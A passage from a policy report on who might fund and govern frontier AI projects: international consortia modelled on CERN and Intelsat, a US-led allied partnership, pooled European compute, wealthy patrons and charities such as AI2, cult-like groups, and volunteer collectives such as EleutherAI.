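- The government nationalises a company midway: 4%.
- It legally compels a company to do the work: 3%.

The participants gave about two-thirds of the total to consortia and contractors, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expects. But they gave a government project only a one-in-three chance of happening, which is far from inevitable. If it did happen, they gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. These are eleven people's guesses, so they are weak evidence, and discussion hardly changed them. Some participants thought that rapid progress could leave the government too little time to act. Progress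 has been very fast and no project has started, so by their reasoning the chance should now be lower.

Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is especially unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and fierce political opposition. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main US share index, so taking away their expected profits from AI could set off a crash. He therefore expects officials to look for a deal that lets the companies make money.

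### Designs for sharing a project

A US project would still leave nearly everyone outside the United States without a say, and the country might struggle to run one alone because the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Several groups have therefore worked out how countries could share a project.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) takes as its model CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the consortium that built the first global satellite network, and Forethought developed a detailed plan from that history in 2026. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the main companies. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for RAND, examines whether many European data centres could work together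 as one.

| Design | Who pays | Who votes | Who hosts the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | The EU and member countries | Member countries | One to five computing sites |
| Intelsat (1964) | Members, who invest and pay for use | Members, in proportion to use; the US had 60.1% | Intelsat owned the satellites; members could own ground stations |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, who buy shares | Countries, in proportion to shares; the US has 52% | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
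| Allied partnership | The US, its allies, companies and investors | The US decides after consulting the others | The US |
| Pooled European compute | RAND proposes no payment scheme | RAND proposes no voting scheme | Many European countries |

### A laboratory like CERN

European governments created CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities, and then for small countries. The computing clusters used for frontier AI also cost far more than any university can pay. A jointly funded laboratory would let countries buy one large cluster instead of several inadequate ones.

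The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a project whose first members would be European countries and trusted research partners such as Canada. Two independent expert boards would advise on the mission and on the release of models, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The think tank suggests setting the project up as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under its existing treaty to run joint research. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that treaties take too long, at least for the EU's own members.

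Money is a bigger problem. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, mostly to secure competitive computing power. At its rate of spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend about that much in one year. The proposed budget, though enormous for a scientific institution, would probably not keep the laboratory at the frontier for three years.

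CERN is also a poor guide to secrecy. Belfield points out that CERN's research has few military uses, so rival states can take part. Frontier AI has many, and he thinks a project that included both the United States and China would be neither feasible nor desirable. The Brussels plan addresses this with tiers of membership that would give newer members less access to sensitive technology. This would make the project safer from spies but give up much of the openness that made CERN an attractive model.

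The researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens do not accept what European officials have been calling a CERN for AI. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argue that scattered investments in computing are not enough and that Europe needs one centre with long-term funding. The nearest thing to such a centre is the European Frontier AI Initiative of France, Germany and the European Commission. It had the backing of 30 leading researchers in January 2026 and was due to launch in late March, according to Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026).

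### A consortium like Intelsat

Intelsat may be a better guide than CERN because it built a commercial technology that also mattered strategically. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Members shared the investment, the returns and the technical information.

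Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% on top of the US votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The three non-European allies could then supply the remaining votes, so Europe could only delay a launch.

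The founders moved quickly because they postponed their hardest disagreements. They signed interim agreements in 1964, launched a satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The United States promised to renegotiate later in return for favourable terms at the start. Those talks began in 1969, and the final agreements did not take effect until 1973. The new terms capped the US vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT.

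This is encouraging for people who worry about slow treaties, but perhaps less than it first appears. Although two years is quick for diplomacy, the computation used to train notable AI models would rise about 18-fold in that time at the growth rate since 2010. The United States also had a huge technical lead in 1964, and the Europeans knew they could not build a rival system. With AI, the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines have more to bargain with, so they could get better terms and might hold out longer for them.

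In its 2026 plan, Forethought adapts this arrangement to AI. The founders would be the United States, four other English-speaking countries that share intelligence with it, and four countries important to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would ban such training outside the project.

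The United States could settle ordinary questions with its 52% of the shares. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, and any four could block a decision. The other countries could not pass a major decision without the United States.

Voting rules do not help much if the country with the data centres ignores them. Forethought therefore wants leaders of all the founding countries to have access to switches that shut the data centres down. It also proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the model and dividing it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. That condition is hard to meet, because a model has to run somewhere to be useful, and whoever controls the data centre at that moment has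 an opportunity to keep it.

The plan is harsh on countries that refuse to join or cooperate. A non-member that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the 10% of shares reserved for such countries. A non-member that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought admits that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some limits on the United States. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its chip factories, because Forethought hopes that China will join later. China might well see the arrangement as an American monopoly that includes a few other countries. Aschenbrenner's version has the same weakness. He would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI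 if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, and he would have the United States enforce the bargain if necessary.

### A US-led allied partnership

Belfield's partnership gives the allies less formal power than either version of Intelsat. The United States would make the decisions, because it would not accept being outvoted and because consensus could lead to gridlock. Allies and companies would negotiate terms before joining, and could object or leave afterwards.

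Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allied countries. Countries that paid more got more access to the technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield notes that the F-35 programme also became notorious for delays and cost overruns, and a shared AI project could have the same problems.

The partnership would begin with a pilot. The current generation of chips would already be sold, so the governments would promise to buy the next one, build a cluster and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would pay for larger clusters and bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Starting small limits how much money the members could lose if the project failed. But private companies would keep racing ahead during the pilot, and it is not obvious why the leading ones would join a project that was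 still behind them.

In return for their money, the allies would gain influence, because they could threaten to leave. Belfield thinks this would force the United States to explain its plans and would make a secret, reckless decision less likely. But the threat depends on the allies having a credible alternative. He considers a rival project that combined Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers and French electricity, and doubts that it would be credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. Allies could probably slow an American project down, but not easily replace it.

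Secrecy is the main objection to including allies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield replies that Americans spied for the Soviet Union too, and that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He would put the clusters in the United States and have its security agencies guard the sites, protect the networks and vet the staff. This protects the model fairly well but gives the host the physical control that Forethought's switches are supposed to limit, so a project has to weigh the risk from foreign spies against the risk from its own largest member.

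Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. He places the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim to settle the debate. Feasibility deserves more than a seventh of the weight, because the allied project's other advantages depend on it being built.

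### Pooling Europe's compute

European countries could also try to share a project without the United States. Their data centres are small and scattered, and until recently a developer had to train a frontier model at a single site. Distributed training lets a developer train one model across several data centres. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele find that this would help Europe with electricity and politics but would not supply any chips.

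Spreading the data centres across several countries makes it easier to get electricity, because power companies are more willing to connect several medium-sized sites than one enormous one. Developers can also apply for grid connections in several countries at once instead of waiting in one queue. More governments get a data centre to show their voters, so they have less reason to fight over the location.

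The difficulty for a shared European project is getting enough chips. RAND counts about 123,000 H100 equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026 and roughly 1.4 million in the United States, a ratio of about eleven to one. If everyone builds what they have planned, Europe would have around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was already using more than RAND's total for the United States, so RAND's count must leave out a good deal, and the ratio is more useful than the totals. Pooling would combine many clusters that are too small for frontier work into one that might be large enough, but a competitor with far more chips would still be ahead.

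Researchers have trained a model across several public supercomputers, but only a very small one. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a model with 0.6 billion parameters across LUMI, Frontier and Snellius. The European Commission and its partners want someone to train a model with more than 400 billion, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026).

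RAND suggests building on EuroHPC, the body through which European countries already share supercomputers, which would at least provide a starting point for dividing costs. Bruegel (2024) reports that the EU and the host countries were to pay equally for EuroHPC's AI upgrades. For much larger planned sites, a €20 billion EU fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, according to the think tank interface, leaving others to pay the rest. Before starting a frontier project, the countries would also need to agree on who may stop a training run and what happens if one of them withdraws its machines halfway through.

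A wider group of countries might do better. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that medium-sized economies could build competitive models if they pooled their computers, researchers and data. By its estimate, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. A project that included every other country would therefore have at most about 10%, even with the EU's share. That might still be enough to train a good model, particularly if the countries concentrated on just one. To stay at the frontier, they would have to buy many more chips, which takes capital, and RAND names a shortage of capital as the main reason Europe has fallen behind.

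## The case for individuals, charities and belief-driven groups

A rich person can fund an AI laboratory without persuading anyone else, and supporters of this kind of funding value that freedom as much as the money. The funder has no quarterly results to defend and no election to win, so the staff can spend years on an idea that others think is foolish, and can put safety or openness ahead of sales.

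OpenAI's founders made this case when they set up the laboratory as a non-profit. OpenAI (2015) argued that researchers without financial obligations "can better focus on a positive human impact". The founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and they wanted there to be a leading institution by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They also planned to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world.

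Patrons are most useful before other people believe in a technology. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims in the years before ChatGPT. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), which reports his testimony, also cites Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech, who says that AI was a risky investment then but is now an ordinary one, like building a car factory ahead of demand. This supports the case for patrons as the first sponsors of an idea, but it also means they have less to add once investors are willing to pay.

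In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that society has long relied on neutral scientists to explain new technologies. As AI research becomes less open, that role passes to companies that much of the public distrusts. Patrons can pay scientists to stay outside those companies.

### OpenAI's years on donations

OpenAI began with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk urged them to announce a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

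The donations came to far less. The non-profit's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, give these figures in millions of dollars:

| Year | Donations | Spending | Pay as a share of spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 59% | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 51% | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 26% | 2.2 |

Donors gave another $33.6 million in 2019, bringing the total to about $131 million, or 13% of the promised $1 billion. The filings are consistent with OpenAI's account that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, but under oath he put the figure at $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The founders had said from the start that they would spend only a tiny fraction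 of the $1 billion in the first few years, which makes the overall shortfall less damning.

Rapidly rising costs were the more serious problem. Spending grew more than fourfold in two years, and by the end of 2018 the non-profit's net assets would have covered about two weeks of spending. Pay fell slightly in 2018, so that year's growth came from other costs, probably mostly compute.

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk explain why. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, thought that AI still lacked key ideas and that finding them depended more on top people than on large clusters. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, because researchers had learned to join hundreds of chips together for one experiment. Before then, a big cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment run faster, so a university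 group could keep up with Google. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had become 10 to 100 times larger.

A month later he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which was more than half of what OpenAI spent in 2017. He thought the hardware for AGI would end up costing less than $10 billion.

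Dependence on one donor made this harder. OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority ownership and the job of chief executive in late 2017, and withheld funding during the negotiations, so Hoffman paid for salaries and operations. OpenAI published this account while fighting Musk in court. Musk told the jury that he had lost confidence in the other leaders and that new investors would soon have diluted his majority. By either account, a donor who supplied nearly a third of the funding could leave the laboratory short of money when he fell out with its managers.

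In early 2018 OpenAI announced gifts from other donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the video-game executive Gabe Newell, and a larger gift from Hoffman. Donations rose by half that year, but spending rose by 80%. In December Musk wrote to the founders that even several hundred million dollars would be too little: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

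In March 2019 the founders turned to investors. OpenAI (2019) described a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors, alongside the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures.

Altman later testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Musk had reached a similar view in 2017, and the tax filings make his claim believable. Whether the change betrayed the donors is still unsettled, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

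Brockman had never expected donations to last. In July 2017 he sketched a path on which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company, and later a government project. He wrote question marks instead of a date for the last step.

### Paul Allen's institute

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle a year before OpenAI began. AI2 has remained a non-profit, so it is a better test of what long-term patronage can do. It took in $206 million and spent $145 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. It had about 200 staff in March 2026.

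AI2's Olmo language models are more open than most open-weight models because AI2 also publishes the training data and code. Lambert, who helped build them, sees this work as research infrastructure. Outsiders can use it to study how training choices affect a model, which helps because AI2's own staff could never investigate all the interesting questions. In late November 2026, AI2 was still releasing training tools, research agents and models that handle images as well as text.

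Lambert also says that Olmo is far from the frontier, even compared with other models of its size. AI2's Tülu 3 405B did better, rivalling models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on several benchmarks, according to Newsday. But AI2 started from Llama 3, so Meta had already paid for the most expensive part of the training. AI2 redid only the later stages, which turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

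In March 2026 AI2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left to work on larger models. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with technology companies was the best use of charitable money. Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, along with a co-leader of the Olmo project and other colleagues.

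A change at AI2's main backer may also have contributed. Allen died in 2018, and the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on his instructions, now provides much of the institute's money. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and would favour practical applications over new foundation models. A spokesperson said that AI2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its strategy. If the reports are right, AI2's research still depended on the priorities of the people who took over Allen's money, even though its researchers had no quarterly targets to meet.

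AI2 has found other sponsors. The US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a five-year programme of open models for science, or about $30 million a year. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave AI2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. This money pays for useful work, but much of it comes from companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on.

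### The first investors in Anthropic

Anthropic's early backers bought shares rather than donating money. Tallinn led the first round, and Anthropic (2021) also listed Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others as investors. The company said it would focus on research for the time being. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round in 2022, which raised $580 million when Anthropic had about 40 staff, or about $14.5 million per employee.

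Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were also among the largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. Their money let the founders build a company around safety research before it had anything to sell. But a patron's fortune can disappear quickly. FTX collapsed within months of the second round, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Anthropic kept the money, and in 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate received about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost $500 million.

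Tallinn has had doubts about the results of such investments. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that a safety-focused company was good, but that founding another AI developer was also proliferation. Before backing Anthropic, he had invested early in DeepMind and donated to OpenAI. A few people worried about AI thus helped start three of the companies now competing to build it.

### Founders who pay their own way

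The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is probably the strongest example of frontier AI funded by a private patron. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money through High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips when it announced an AGI laboratory in 2023. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that curiosity was a main motive, and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest because they wanted a way to cash out. In 2024 he said that the problem was the US ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

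In January 2025, DeepSeek came close to the American leaders with a reasoning model called R1, which anyone could download. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training run of the underlying model at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people took this for the cost of the whole project, although the report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the years in which the hedge fund bought chips and trained engineers to use them, and few patrons have a business that can supply both.

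A founder's wealth can allow him to put safety first, but it doesn't guarantee that he will. After leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a for-profit company and raised billions from outside investors, even though he was one of the richest people in the world. At the 2026 trial, he agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk", including at xAI.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, comes closer to the ideal. He founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024 and promised that it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and be free from short-term commercial pressure. Venture capital firms gave it $1 billion when it had about ten employees, and it raised another $2 billion in 2025. That November, Sutskever argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this money goes further than it seems, because larger companies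 spend so much of theirs on serving customers.

Even so, $3 billion would have covered only about nine months of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025, and Anthropic's spending has risen steeply since then. Gross, a co-founder, also left for Meta in mid-2025 despite the company's independence.

### Could a private cult build it?

A "private cult" here means a group with a shared doctrine, a leader or inner circle with strong authority, and members who give far more labour, money or secrecy than an employer could expect. In theory, such a sponsor could run a project more cheaply and make it harder to detect. Its engineers might work for little pay, hand over their savings and turn down large offers from competitors.

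The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, partly fit this pattern. Its first aim was to build a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky wanted a small team of exceptionally able and careful people, and thought insight would matter more than large computers. Sutskever held a similar view in early 2016. The institute had a strong doctrine and dedicated supporters, but it was not much like a cult, because people argued with Yudkowsky constantly and in public.

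The institute never built the system. Yudkowsky came to think that making such an AI safe was much harder than he had assumed, and the institute turned to research on that problem. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its largest effect on who builds AI may have come through its 2010 conference. DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg used the conference to reach Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

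Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded the church Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. Wired's *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2017) reported that its plans included funding research to help create that AI. TechCrunch's *Anthony Levandowski closes his Church of AI* (2021) reported that the church had never held regular meetings and that Levandowski gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights charity. He announced a revival in 2023. The church showed no sign of having the committed members or money that a technical project needs.

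Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had both. It had thousands of members, businesses, trained scientists and, by an estimate in a 1995 US Senate staff report, about $1 billion in assets. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered programmes to make biological and chemical weapons. Danzig and colleagues (2011) reconstructed these programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

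The biological programme failed. Members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, but they had grown a harmless vaccine strain. The chemists did make the nerve agent sarin, which other countries had produced decades earlier. They also built a plant to make about 70 tonnes of it, but leaks and accidents kept it from reaching full production. In March 1995 members released a hastily made, impure batch on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

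Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum's hierarchy made it easy to start the programmes and pay for them, but distorted how members developed and judged them. That would be a serious handicap in AI research, where most ideas fail and someone has to tell the leader when they do. Aum's money and staff would also fall far short of what a frontier AI project needs. Still, Aum did enormous harm with old technology and mediocre work, and a sect that wanted to misuse AI could download an open-weight model instead of training a frontier model itself.

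### Who calls AI laboratories cult-like

Some critics think the danger is already inside the AI industry. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the movement worried about AI risk had "developed into a cult". He pointed to its extreme beliefs and compared it with earlier groups that expected the end of the world. His firm invests in AI and would lose from strict regulation, but it helped fund Safe Superintelligence, a company founded because of this worry.

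Other critics have described behaviour inside the organisations. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, The Atlantic, 2023) reports that Sutskever led employees in chants of "Feel the AGI" and burned a wooden effigy representing AI with bad aims. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), by the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, describes secrecy, a belief that the fate of the world depended on a few people, and mental breakdowns, including her own. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she blamed MIRI for harm that came largely from a separate social circle.

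Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, argues in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that the community as a whole is not a cult but that several small, harmful groups have formed within it or at its edges. Prosecutors have charged some members of one such group, the Zizians, with murder. Brennan thinks people who believe they must save the world, and who cut themselves off from friends outside the group, are especially vulnerable.

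Yudkowsky had answered the general charge of cultishness years earlier. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007) argued that any group with a cause tends to become hostile to outsiders and dissent, so its members must constantly resist this. On this view, cultish behaviour is a reason to criticise a group but is weak evidence about whether its beliefs are true.

The evidence for strong authority at the AI companies is weak. When Sutskever helped dismiss Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Sutskever soon signed their letter. Their threat could have come from loyalty to Altman, but they also had valuable shares to protect. Staff often move between competitors, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

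Vox reported in 2024, however, that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A company can thus use money to prevent some of the criticism that devotion prevents in a sect.

Shared belief doesn't make specialists cheap either. Sutskever told the New York Times that he had turned down offers several times larger than OpenAI's, so the mission did save OpenAI money. But it still paid him $1.9 million in 2016, about a sixth of its $11.2 million budget.

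### What a patron can buy now

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $107 million a day. At that rate, the money charities and early patrons have supplied would not have lasted long. The table includes figures from Fund for Science and Technology (2025) and *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026).

| Money | Amount | Time it would pay for Anthropic's compute |
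|---|---|---|
| AI2's spending in 2024 | $145 million | 1.4 days |
| Fund for Science and Technology, minimum grants over four years | $500 million | 5 days |
| Anthropic's first two funding rounds | $704 million | 7 days |
| OpenAI Foundation, grants pledged for one year | $1 billion | 9 days |
| Fund for Science and Technology, all its assets | $3.1 billion | 29 days |
| Gates Foundation, budget for 2026 | $9 billion | 12 weeks |

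Only a handful of people could consider paying for a frontier project alone. Forbes put Musk's fortune at about $500 billion in October 2025. Anthropic's operating expenses, including staff, ran at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so $500 billion could cover them for roughly seven years if they stopped growing. But Musk's wealth is mostly shares in his own companies, and selling a large part of them would push the price down.

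A patron with less money can still pay to start a lab. The price has risen from $124 million for Anthropic in 2021 to $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and both companies then needed more. Patrons can also fund work that companies neglect, such as AI2's open training recipes. Tens of millions of dollars a year is a substantial budget for such work.

Buying control of an established builder is much harder. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, so half of it would have cost about $426 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation would still have controlled the company. At Anthropic, the founders' single share would still outvote a patron on general matters. A patron who wants control generally has to be involved when the founders write the company's rules.

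## The case for volunteers and open collectives

Volunteers rarely have much money to put into AI, but they give their time, their skills and sometimes the use of their own computers. Their supporters argue that AI from such projects can belong to everyone, and that this matters more than how fast the work goes.

### The argument for common ownership

AI affects many people who have no say in how companies build it. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compares developers' choices with regulations because both shape people's lives, but developers don't have to consult anybody. For example, companies had trained most large language models mainly on English text, which suited some users much better than others.

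"Belonging to everyone" could mean that anyone may use the system, that anyone may help decide how to build it, or that everyone gets a share of the income. Volunteer projects mostly offer free use. Anyone can download their models and data, but downloading a model doesn't give people a vote on the next one, and there is usually no income to share. Someone who cares most about votes may prefer a government project. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) argues that elected governments should lead the development of AGI, but would borrow open standards and a network of research institutions from ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

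Supporters also want outsiders to be able to inspect AI. Stella Biderman, head of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, made this case to US senators in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. If the training data is open, writers can check whether a developer used their work, and researchers can tell whether a model has produced something new or repeated a passage from its training data. Biderman said that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of closed models.

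Closed models can also go to waste. In 2022 Google built Minerva, a model for mathematics, but mathematicians outside the company could not use it. EleutherAI and its partners released their own mathematics models, and academics at more than a dozen universities wrote to say how they hoped to use them.

Open projects may find talent that companies miss. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes people with little computer science and no research experience who became core contributors or led projects within weeks. The paper calls this evidence anecdotal, but the idea is plausible because a company has to choose whom to hire before it sees them work, while an open project can let anyone try.

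The last argument is that openness makes researchers less dependent on a few companies, because a developer can't cut off researchers who have their own copy of a capable model. Openness also has drawbacks, some of which Phang and colleagues admit. Competitors with more chips can take an idea and publish first, and a laboratory that holds its discussions in public can't check every conversation for dangerous information.

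### Four meanings of "grassroots"

People use the word "grassroots" for at least four arrangements, which differ in what the participants give and who pays for the computing.

| Arrangement | What participants give | Who pays for the computing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid contributors | Time and skill | Usually an outside sponsor | EleutherAI before 2023 |
| Donated computers | Spare processing time | The computers' owners | Folding@home |
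| Contributors paid in tokens | Processing time, in return for cryptocurrency | Ultimately, whoever buys the tokens | Covenant-72B |
| Companies that release open weights | Nothing until the release | The company | DeepSeek |

Other sciences have used donated computers on a large scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two million volunteer devices ran protein simulations for Folding@home. Gensyn's *GPT@home* puts their combined speed at 2.4 × 10^18 calculations per second, fifteen times that of the largest supercomputer of the time, and the peak speed of the cluster that trained GPT-4 at 6.28 × 10^18.

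Gensyn thinks volunteering limits the size of such projects because the volunteers bear all the costs, so it favours paying them in tokens. It has a commercial interest in this view because it is building a network that would pay people this way. Payment could attract many more machines, as it did for Bitcoin. But people who provide chips for a reward are more like small suppliers than volunteers, and they may leave if the token's price falls. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B show that people can now train language models on computers connected over the internet, though a model's size is a poor guide to its quality.

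Open-weight companies let everyone use their models for free, but their paid staff decide what to build. Biderman points out that even companies that still release their models increasingly keep training details secret. Outsiders can then run and modify the models, but they can't check what went into them.

The best-known volunteer projects in AI belong mainly to the first row of the table. Their members worked without pay, and someone else supplied the chips for training.

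| Release | Date | Size | Who supplied the chips for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | January 2021 | About 800 gigabytes of text | None needed |
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Google |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | CoreWeave, a cloud company |
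| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion parameters | The French state |
| LAION-5B (LAION) | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions | A German public supercomputer, for test models |

### EleutherAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3. OpenAI had described the 175-billion-parameter model but had not released it. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

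EleutherAI's members had to collect their own training text because OpenAI had not published its data. They built the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia. They used chips from a Google programme that lends them free to researchers who apply, according to Analytics India Magazine. The members then left the two GPT-Neo models on their hard drives for months because they did not think anyone would care about such small models, and EleutherAI recalls that they were surprised when people did.

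A model as large as GPT-3 needed a bigger sponsor. In January 2021 EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would provide the chips for free. In return, the volunteers would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. Biderman told members that CoreWeave was eager to break Microsoft's monopoly. The finished model also gave CoreWeave a product, which it and a partner offered through a new online service.

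A global chip shortage then delayed the work for months. When training started, it crashed more than once because the volunteers forgot to clear space for saved copies of the model. GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. It was still the largest open language model at its release, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth.

EleutherAI nearly collapsed after this success. Leahy and Black started an AI safety company called Conjecture, Gao went to OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the people who knew how to build image generators. EleutherAI explained in its own history that "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Biderman also concluded that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free.

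In early 2023 Biderman and two colleagues turned EleutherAI into a non-profit research institute. EleutherAI announced that more than twenty regular contributors were working on research full-time, and said that most people could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. Its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Many of the core members ended up in salaried jobs, either at the institute or at companies.

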